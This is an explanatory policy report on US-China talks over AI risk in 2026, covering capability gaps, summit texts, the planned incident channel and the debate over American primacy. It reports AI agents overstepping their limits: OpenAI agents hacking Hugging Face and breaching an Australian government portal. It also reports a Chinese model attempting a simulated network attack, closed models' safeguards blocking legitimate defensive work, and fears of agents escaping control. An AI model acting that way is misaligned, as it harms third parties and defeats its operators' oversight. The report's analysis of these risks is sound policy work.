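# AI cooperation between the United States and China, shared rules, and access for the Global South

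## The two AI powers and the terms of the debate

Cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) between the United States and China means any arrangement through which the two governments try to reduce the dangers of AI together, from occasional meetings of officials to a treaty with inspectors. Companies in the two countries build most frontier models, which are the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and both governments treat the technology as a contest for economic and military advantage. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", while Beijing's texts use "AI". Researchers use the single word "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that far surpasses humans across nearly all intellectual work.

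Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Measured by ownership instead of location, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. That figure excludes chips smuggled past American export controls, which ban sales of listed goods to certain buyers or require a licence for them. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The United States and China together account for nearly all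 the estimated compute behind frontier models, according to Dror Poleg's charts of Epoch's database of notable models.

The United States also leads China in private AI investment and AI revenue. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China, and $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States. Private investment excludes state funding, so it is an imperfect measure of AI spending in China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic earn together from AI.

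*China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, divides China's developers into technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a few start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Most release their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models that stay on servers they control.

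### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates of the capability gap usually take the form of a lag. An evaluator finds the American model that a Chinese model roughly equals and counts the months between the two release dates. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which merges many test scores into one number. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, published UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in CAISI (2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Their results range from four months to eight, and they measure different things:

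| Evaluator | Models compared | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese against best American, since 2023 | General index | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the American frontier | Five domains, from cyber to mathematics | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 against American models | Overall, and cyber alone | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
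| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | Cyber only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight against best closed, since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |

The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between the United States and China. The two nearly coincide in UK AISI's test because both open models were Chinese and the closed ones were American. But Alibaba offered its Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and OpenAI has published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. If China's best closed model beats its best open one, China is closer to the frontier than the open-weight figure suggests. If an American company released the best open model, the open-weight gap would shrink without any change in China's capabilities.

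UK AISI's range also covers two different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that test particular cyber skills, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not itself at the frontier, so it lagged the frontier by more than seven months on long attacks. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI also found, separately, that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on cyber tasks, which makes the four-month figure fairly solid for GLM-5.2.

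CAISI calculates its overall scores with a method used in exam marking. It treats each model *i* as a student with ability θᵢ and each task *j* as a question with difficulty δⱼ, and sets the probability of success at σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. CAISI fits these values to the results, weighting each domain equally, to get one score per model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high. DeepSeek's own published results imply a lag of only about two months. CAISI's longer estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its tests beforehand and included some that are not public, while DeepSeek chose which tests to report. However, CAISI is an agency of one of the two competitors.

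The claim that China has caught up relies on a different measure, the gap in scores. Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by Business Today (2026), found that the performance gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model leading by 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. A small difference in score can represent months of development. On the Epoch index, the four-month lag of open models corresponded to 8 points, while frontier models score a little over 150.

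How the two countries compare also depends on the task. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a public leaderboard, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

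Dating models by public release probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their most capable models for months while Chinese developers rush theirs out, and adds roughly two months to the gap to account for this. The gap may also be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, gives an estimate of up to nine months. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The firm had recently changed its method in ways that put Chinese models at some disadvantage, so their weaker showing is hard to interpret. The better evidence supports a lag of six to eight months for general capability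 in 2026, and a shorter one for the best open models on cyber.

For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would need to be and got no clear answer. She finds that the discussion keeps shifting from model capability to China's engineers, electricity or data, none of which makes up for its shortage of advanced chips.

### Four kinds of danger

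Misuse by third parties is the use of a model by criminals, terrorists or other outsiders to do harm. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is evidence only about small, weakly protected networks. But Moonshot had announced that it would publish the model's weights within days. UK AISI points out that once a developer publishes weights, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that models able to speed up cyber threats dramatically were only months away.

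Accidents and loss of control can happen without a malicious user. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Roytburg reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a case is a loss of control, rather than an accident, if the operator could not have stopped its models in time.

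Military escalation is the danger that AI in weapons, intelligence or command systems pushes a crisis towards war. In the best-known example of the mechanism, which predates modern AI, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles in September 1983, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An AI system that filtered such warnings, or left commanders less time to doubt them, could remove the chance to make that judgement. Kyle Chan testified to a US congressional committee in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and offence.

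Concentration of power is the danger that a few companies or governments gain decisive control over everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that such control worried him more than powerful AI itself. His staff had tried to use closed American models to fight off that summer's attack, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they turned to an open Chinese model.

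Some of these dangers give the United States and China a reason to cooperate, since a terrorist's cyberattack or a runaway AI agent could harm both. But the two countries are divided over concentration of power. Many Americans fear above all that an authoritarian government will hold the most powerful AI, while Beijing presents its open models and its new international body as a remedy for American dominance.

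### Five levels of cooperation

The lightest form of cooperation is talking. Officials meet to explain their policies and fears, as American and Chinese officials did around the September 2026 summit. Notifying goes further because a government has to admit that something went wrong. It usually involves an incident channel, a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious event involving AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Washington had proposed one.

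Sharing safety methods means exchanging test procedures, results or techniques for securing models. Britain and the United States did this as allies when they jointly tested Kimi K3. Sharing is riskier between rivals, because a good test for a dangerous ability can also reveal how to build it.

Agreeing on limits means each side promises not to do something it otherwise could. Such a promise depends on verification, which is how each party checks that the others comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be a place to start. Finally, building joint institutions gives cooperation permanent staff and procedures. One such body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026 without the United States.

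States need not go through these levels in order. Roytburg reports that Amodei would begin with small limits and verification, then add a worldwide alert system. WAICO became an institution before its members had agreed on any limits with Washington.

### Two countries or many

A deal between the United States and China can move quickly, since only two parties must agree, and it covers most of the companies at the frontier. But it binds only those two countries, so it doesn't reach a developer who moves elsewhere or a group in a third country running a downloaded model. A governance regime is the set of shared rules, institutions and procedures by which states manage a common problem, whether or not a treaty binds them. A multilateral regime includes many states, which makes agreement slower but widens its reach. Some of the states outside the pair also control essential parts of the AI supply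 chain. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The two forms can also be combined, with the great powers settling terms that others later join.

For most governments the more pressing worry is exclusion. The AI divide is the gap between and within countries in the ability to use, build and govern AI, and it adds to the older digital divide in internet access. The United States hosts more than ten times as many data centres as any other country. The divide most affects the Global South, the loose group of developing and emerging countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. China counts itself as a member, but others dispute this. Two common proposals for narrowing the divide are capacity building and benefit sharing. Capacity building means providing the training, infrastructure, funding and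 institutional help that let a country use and govern AI itself. Benefit sharing means giving countries without frontier AI a share of its gains through access, compute, technology or money. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If many states see safety rules that way, it will be hard to persuade them to join a regime built on those rules.

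There are four competing views on what should happen next. Those who put the American lead first want to secure it through tighter chip controls. Anthropic, which itself sells frontier models, is among them and urges policymakers to give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Advocates of limited cooperation expect the rivalry to last but want the two governments to work together on narrow dangers that threaten both. Supporters of binding limits consider the most advanced AI too dangerous to race for and want a verified agreement to restrict or halt its development. Those who favour rules made by all countries object to a settlement between two powers and want every state to have a say in the rules and a share of the benefits.

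## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up an incident channel. They have signed no treaty on AI, and neither has promised the other that it will limit the models its companies build. Most of these commitments exist as parallel statements, in which each government gives its own account of what they agreed. The newest, from a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, are based on spoken remarks by President Donald Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

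### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to start talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reports that both sides called the meeting "constructive", but it ended without a joint statement or any specific commitment.

The two governments had different ideas of what the talks were for, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI. Chinese officials saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier talks on climate change had done. In August 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met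 Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing. China's account of that meeting pointed to a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but none had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi made the most precise commitment of the period when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They were meeting in Lima on the sidelines of the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies. Both governments included the point in their own summaries of the meeting.

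The statement covers only the decision to launch, so it would allow an AI system to filter the warnings that reach a president. In the 1983 false alarm, the danger came from a faulty warning. The statement also has no means of verification. According to an analysis published in China-US Focus after the Geneva talks, a formal AI treaty was unlikely anytime soon, and parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify or enforce.

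### Beijing, May 2026

Xi put AI back on the leaders' agenda when he met Trump in South Korea on 30 October 2025. He listed it among the areas where the two countries could work together, alongside telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. It was unclear how the White House had responded, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025).

At their summit in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed this on 19 May when asked at a daily briefing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda for the dialogue and didn't say which agencies would run it.

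The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) found that the two governments' accounts of the summit differed on commercial deals, geopolitics and rare earth exports. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) adopted Xi's language about a constructive relationship of strategic stability.

The AI dialogue took four months to begin. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington. They did, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks, held in the United States. China's commerce ministry called the meeting their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話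 登場*, from the Taiwanese daily UDN, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired it together. The two sides discussed risks and public benefits, agreed to create a channel for major AI incidents, and planned another round before the end of the year.

Security officials and diplomats led the American side of the dialogue in Geneva, but in 2026 the Treasury led it as part of tariff negotiations. This was closer to how China had seen the talks in 2024. It also gave the talks a regular schedule and the attention of a senior cabinet member, both of which the Geneva talks had lacked.

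### Washington, September 2026

Neither Trump nor Xi went into the Washington summit asking for limits on AI. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that he had dismissed fears that AI could threaten human existence as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and that the Chinese leadership had accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control.

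The governments again published separate texts. Late on 25 September the White House issued a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next day Beijing issued a list of eight points, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI, which is three sentences long. The Chinese passage has the same length and nearly the same wording:

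| | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
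| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Both agree to establish one for AI incidents |
| Choice of term | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Absent from the eight points |

The closely matching wording suggests that officials negotiated the passage together and then adapted it for each capital. The texts also match in substance. Both create a forum for exchanging views, which commits neither side to a decision, and both include a commitment to open an incident channel but no date for opening it.

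The main disagreement is over the name. Trump wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the term super intelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China neither confirmed nor denied this. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", which politely lets Washington use the term without China adopting it. The dispute has no practical effect for now, but it could matter if a later administration read the term in researchers' narrower sense, because a channel for incidents involving superintelligence would then cover few, if any, of the incidents that have happened so far.

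*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some commentators likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The agreement behind that hotline was more detailed. Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum in June 1963 to set it up, with an annex that specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. The U.S. and Chinese texts each give the 2026 channel one sentence. The Chinese text also reports a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it doesn't connect this to AI.

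CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups it created as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

Over the following weeks, officials on both sides described ambitions that went beyond the texts. Bessent said future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 23 October, Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as quoted in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

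Bessent went furthest in a speech in New York on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such exchanges would go beyond talking and notifying, but he presented them as an expectation, and neither of the September texts mentions testing.

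### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit. The available written record of what they said about AI is thin and comes from the Chinese side. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* quotes the Xinhua passage, which does not mention Trump agreeing.

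Bessent and Trump made the two larger claims the next day. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. At the White House, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". By late November, no known published text, American or Chinese, contained either commitment.

Bessent's own account doesn't make clear which military decisions should involve humans. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to the launch of a major military operation. The first would require a person to be involved in every AI-assisted choice of target. The last would require a human only to launch the operation, so a commander could order an attack and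 let a swarm of drones pick its own targets.

The word "involved" is also weaker than the "control" of the Lima statement, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendations in seconds is involved but may not be in control. The 2024 nuclear commitment is therefore firmer on paper, although the one Bessent described covers far more of what armed forces do. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets his claim beside Xinhua's report of Xi's words, and the Chinese wording doesn't mention the military. China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but its published words don't confirm it.

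Even less is known about the guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced them midway through his remarks but did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. He may have meant only the human involvement Bessent had described.

The announcement was nonetheless a change for Trump. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The day before the announcement, he told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

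The two positions are compatible if Trump objects to rules made by many countries but accepts a bargain between two. In the same sentence, however, he rejected "anything to control and stifle SI". That probably rules out a cap on training or a delay before release. It still allows rules about who may order an attack or about warning the other side of an accident, since these leave developers free to build what they like. If the guardrails are ever written down, they are therefore more likely to restrict how governments use AI than how companies develop it.

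### The November round of the dialogue

UDN reports that the two governments confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round. Officials were still settling the agenda and participants in online and in-person meetings, and preparations ran through the trade mechanism as before. It is unconfirmed whether the round took place, who attended or what resulted. UDN does not name Bessent and He, who chaired the September round, as heads of delegation for November, though they would be the obvious choices.

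Accounts differ on which talks were the first and on what the promised November exchange was, which makes the promise harder to check. China's commerce ministry counted the September talks as the first under the trade mechanism, so the September texts refer to the "next" exchange. Yeni Şafak describes the November talks as the first. The Korea Times took the promised exchange to be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If officials did not meet on 27 November, either government could still say that the Shenzhen meeting had fulfilled the September commitment.

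### What the incident channel still lacks

Trump and Xi were due to work out the details of the incident channel in Shenzhen, according to Daily Sabah. None appear in the reports of what Bessent and Trump said the next day. Shortly after the September summit, Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) added that it had no starting date. The published texts leave at least these points open:

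- The threshold for an alert. Both texts say "incidents" without qualification, while Bessent spoke in November of "serious incidents". Neither government has said whether seriousness depends on deaths, on financial damage, or on whether the operator has lost control.
- Whose incidents count. Companies run most frontier models, and a government can only pass on what a company tells it. It is also unclear whether harm to a third country would count. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, a case in which China was not the victim.
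- The content of an alert. The receiving government needs enough technical detail to protect its own networks, but the same detail could expose a weakness in the sender's systems or a capability it would rather hide.
- Staffing. The texts name no office that would send or receive alerts, and they do not say whether anyone would be on duty at night. The Treasury and China's vice premier negotiated the channel, but neither is an obvious choice to judge whether an AI agent has escaped.
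- Duties after an alert. Nothing obliges the sender to shut a system down, or the receiver to reply, investigate or keep the information secret.
- The boundary with military channels. If an AI system belonging to one side's armed forces malfunctioned, officials would have to decide whether to use the AI channel or the crisis line that the two militaries are negotiating.

The staffing gap matters more than the lack of a precise threshold. Two governments can open a line and learn from practice what deserves a call, but staffing is harder to improvise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that both countries need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response, and that without them the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". An official who receives a warning about a runaway agent at night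 must be able to reach someone who understands it and someone else who can act on it.

Whether a country has duties after sending an alert affects the risk of escalation. A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose views the newsletter aisafetychina summarises, warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Calling to say it was an accident helps only if the other side believes it. The caller would be more credible if it had already promised to stop the system and explain what happened, but neither government has promised this.

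### Whether the commitments will last

None of these commitments needed approval from the US Congress, so they were quick to reach and are easy to drop. Either president can let the dialogue lapse by not scheduling the next meeting. The Diplomat noted in October 2025 that several informal deals between the two countries had fallen apart that year because the two sides "couldn't agree on what they had agreed upon". This is less likely to happen with the AI passages of September 2026, since the two texts nearly match, but the risk is high for the Shenzhen claims because there is no text to compare.

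The Democrats' win in the midterm elections of November 2026 has a limited effect on the talks, because the president conducts diplomacy. A hostile Congress cannot easily end the talks or make Trump continue them. It can hold hearings, write its own rules on chip exports, and decide how much money goes to the agencies that test models. That funding could matter most, since an incident channel depends on people who can assess an incident.

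The election also drew attention to the problems AI causes at home. KJZZ reports that voters of both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres, and that a rising number of technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. This gives him a reason to appear to be managing the risks. But the complaints are about noise, pollution and failing services at home, which an agreement with China would do little to fix. Trump responded by urging communities to let data centre companies build and to make them pay.

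The split in Trump's cabinet is a more immediate threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a harder line. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Lutnick's department tightened the restrictions on chips. Bessent has played down the differences and says that everyone follows Trump's instructions.

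The man who leads the dialogue for the United States is the more hawkish of the two, which helps the talks. Critics in Washington will find it harder to attack them as a concession to Beijing when the chief American negotiator also wants to restrict China's access to chips. But the talks depend heavily on him. The published texts give no other American official responsibility for them, and a successor at the Treasury might not care about AI.

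The link to trade is a further weakness. The current trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and Mint reports that the two countries extended it to about 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the meetings at which officials discuss AI could end too. Beijing has suspended talks with Washington before. In August 2022 it cancelled meetings on preventing dangerous encounters at sea, held under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The meetings resumed only in 2024.

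Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, nevertheless treat the maritime agreement as a useful model. They conclude from it and similar cases that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow, and both sides see practical or strategic value in taking part. The AI dialogue only partly meets those conditions. Both governments see some value in it, and China has asked for cooperation on AI at every summit since October 2025. But the published texts schedule only one meeting at a time, and "risks and benefits" is a very broad subject. The incident channel is narrower, so it is more likely to continue if relations worsen, provided it has staff before the first emergency.

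Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. That is their next chance to put the Shenzhen claims in writing, a few weeks before the trade truce runs out.

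## The case for keeping the American lead first

Nothing Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 requires the United States to give up any of its lead in AI, and a number of American officials, executives and analysts want to keep it that way. They think the United States should secure its lead before accepting limits shared with China, or not accept them at all. They argue that advanced AI may give decisive military and economic power to whoever gets it first, and that an authoritarian state should not have that power. They also argue that only a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down to make its systems safe, and they expect Beijing to bargain seriously about safety only with a rival it has little hope of overtaking.

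### Who holds this view

The Trump administration made American primacy official policy in July 2025 with an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". The plan treats dominance in AI as a foundation of national security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*) and calls for American technological dominance to be "unquestioned and unchallenged". In September 2026, Trump opposed calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

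Bessent has the same goal but is more interested in talking with China. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times. But he expected them to find new areas in which to manage risks together as the technology advances.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful about how far talks can go. VOA reports that he thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He still thinks dialogue can help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

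Those who want to keep the American lead differ most over whether the United States should ever use that lead to slow down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump against a slowdown and attacks the plan of Dario Amodei, who wants to keep the lead and also slow down.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

In the summer of 2026, Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its own next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he fears could outrun human control. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

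His remedy is "pacing". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the access an employee would have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
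3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants to widen the lead to give democracies what he calls "breathing room", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He opposes selling AI chips to China and wants to penalise unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He thinks a global agreement to pause is unlikely.

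Amodei (2026) went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also praised the incident channel with China, called for maintaining export controls, and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Amodei has an obvious interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai found that his earlier policy proposals overlapped closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. Other executives have promoted the race too. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then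 head of the data company Scale AI, addressed to Trump in January 2025: "America Must Win the AI War." None of this refutes the argument, but it is a reason to seek outside evidence for what these companies claim about China and their own caution.

### Whether a lead brings decisive power

Former White House official Tarun Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that American military, economic and scientific leadership may depend on winning at the AI frontier (Chhabra 2025). The best evidence so far comes from cyber operations. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the fullest published statement of the case for primacy, reports that after the company gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese state could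 have used it to find and exploit those bugs before anyone fixed them.

Anthropic also reports that China's armed forces already use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It expects that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Better models would also speed up research on semiconductors and biotechnology, so a lead in AI could produce leads in other fields.

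Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI. A better model doesn't supply the minerals, factories and trained units that an army needs to fight with drones. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and uses AI in more of its factories. In his view, an advantage matters militarily if it defeats the other side's countermeasures, works at scale, and outlasts the next model release.

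Anthropic concedes part of this. It warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. It also says the competition has no finish line, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a decisive victory.

Supporters of primacy can answer that a small lead may grow. A company with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods, and once AI does much of the research itself, each improvement speeds up the next. A gap of a few months could then become one that China cannot close. But Amodei wants to restrain this recursive self-improvement by law. If the United States does so, a small lead is less likely to become decisive. If it doesn't, it accepts the risk of losing control that led him to call for pacing. The cyber evidence shows that being first can bring a serious temporary advantage, but lasting dominance remains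 a forecast.

### Whether an authoritarian state should hold that power

Anthropic's argument against Chinese leadership in AI concerns repression as well as China's foreign policy. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch, censor and arrest others, and those people can refuse. Powerful AI could do much of this work instead. In the western region of Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data for surveillance on a scale that human officers could not achieve alone. China has also exported such technology to other autocratic governments.

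Critics rarely dispute that China uses AI for censorship and policing. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accepts this but argues that the United States is the country now relying on AI for military dominance, with Anthropic's help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei himself calling AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control data centres and can influence millions of users. Bauschard asks why anyone assumes that governments would still control an AI powerful enough to overturn the balance of power.

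Anthropic replies that elected governments should set the rules for AI, since voters can remove them. That is a good reason to prefer American leadership to Chinese leadership, but a weaker reason to support an overwhelming American lead, which would leave other countries dependent on a government they cannot vote out. An American lead also does little for people in Xinjiang, because the Chinese state can run its surveillance on models that are months behind the frontier.

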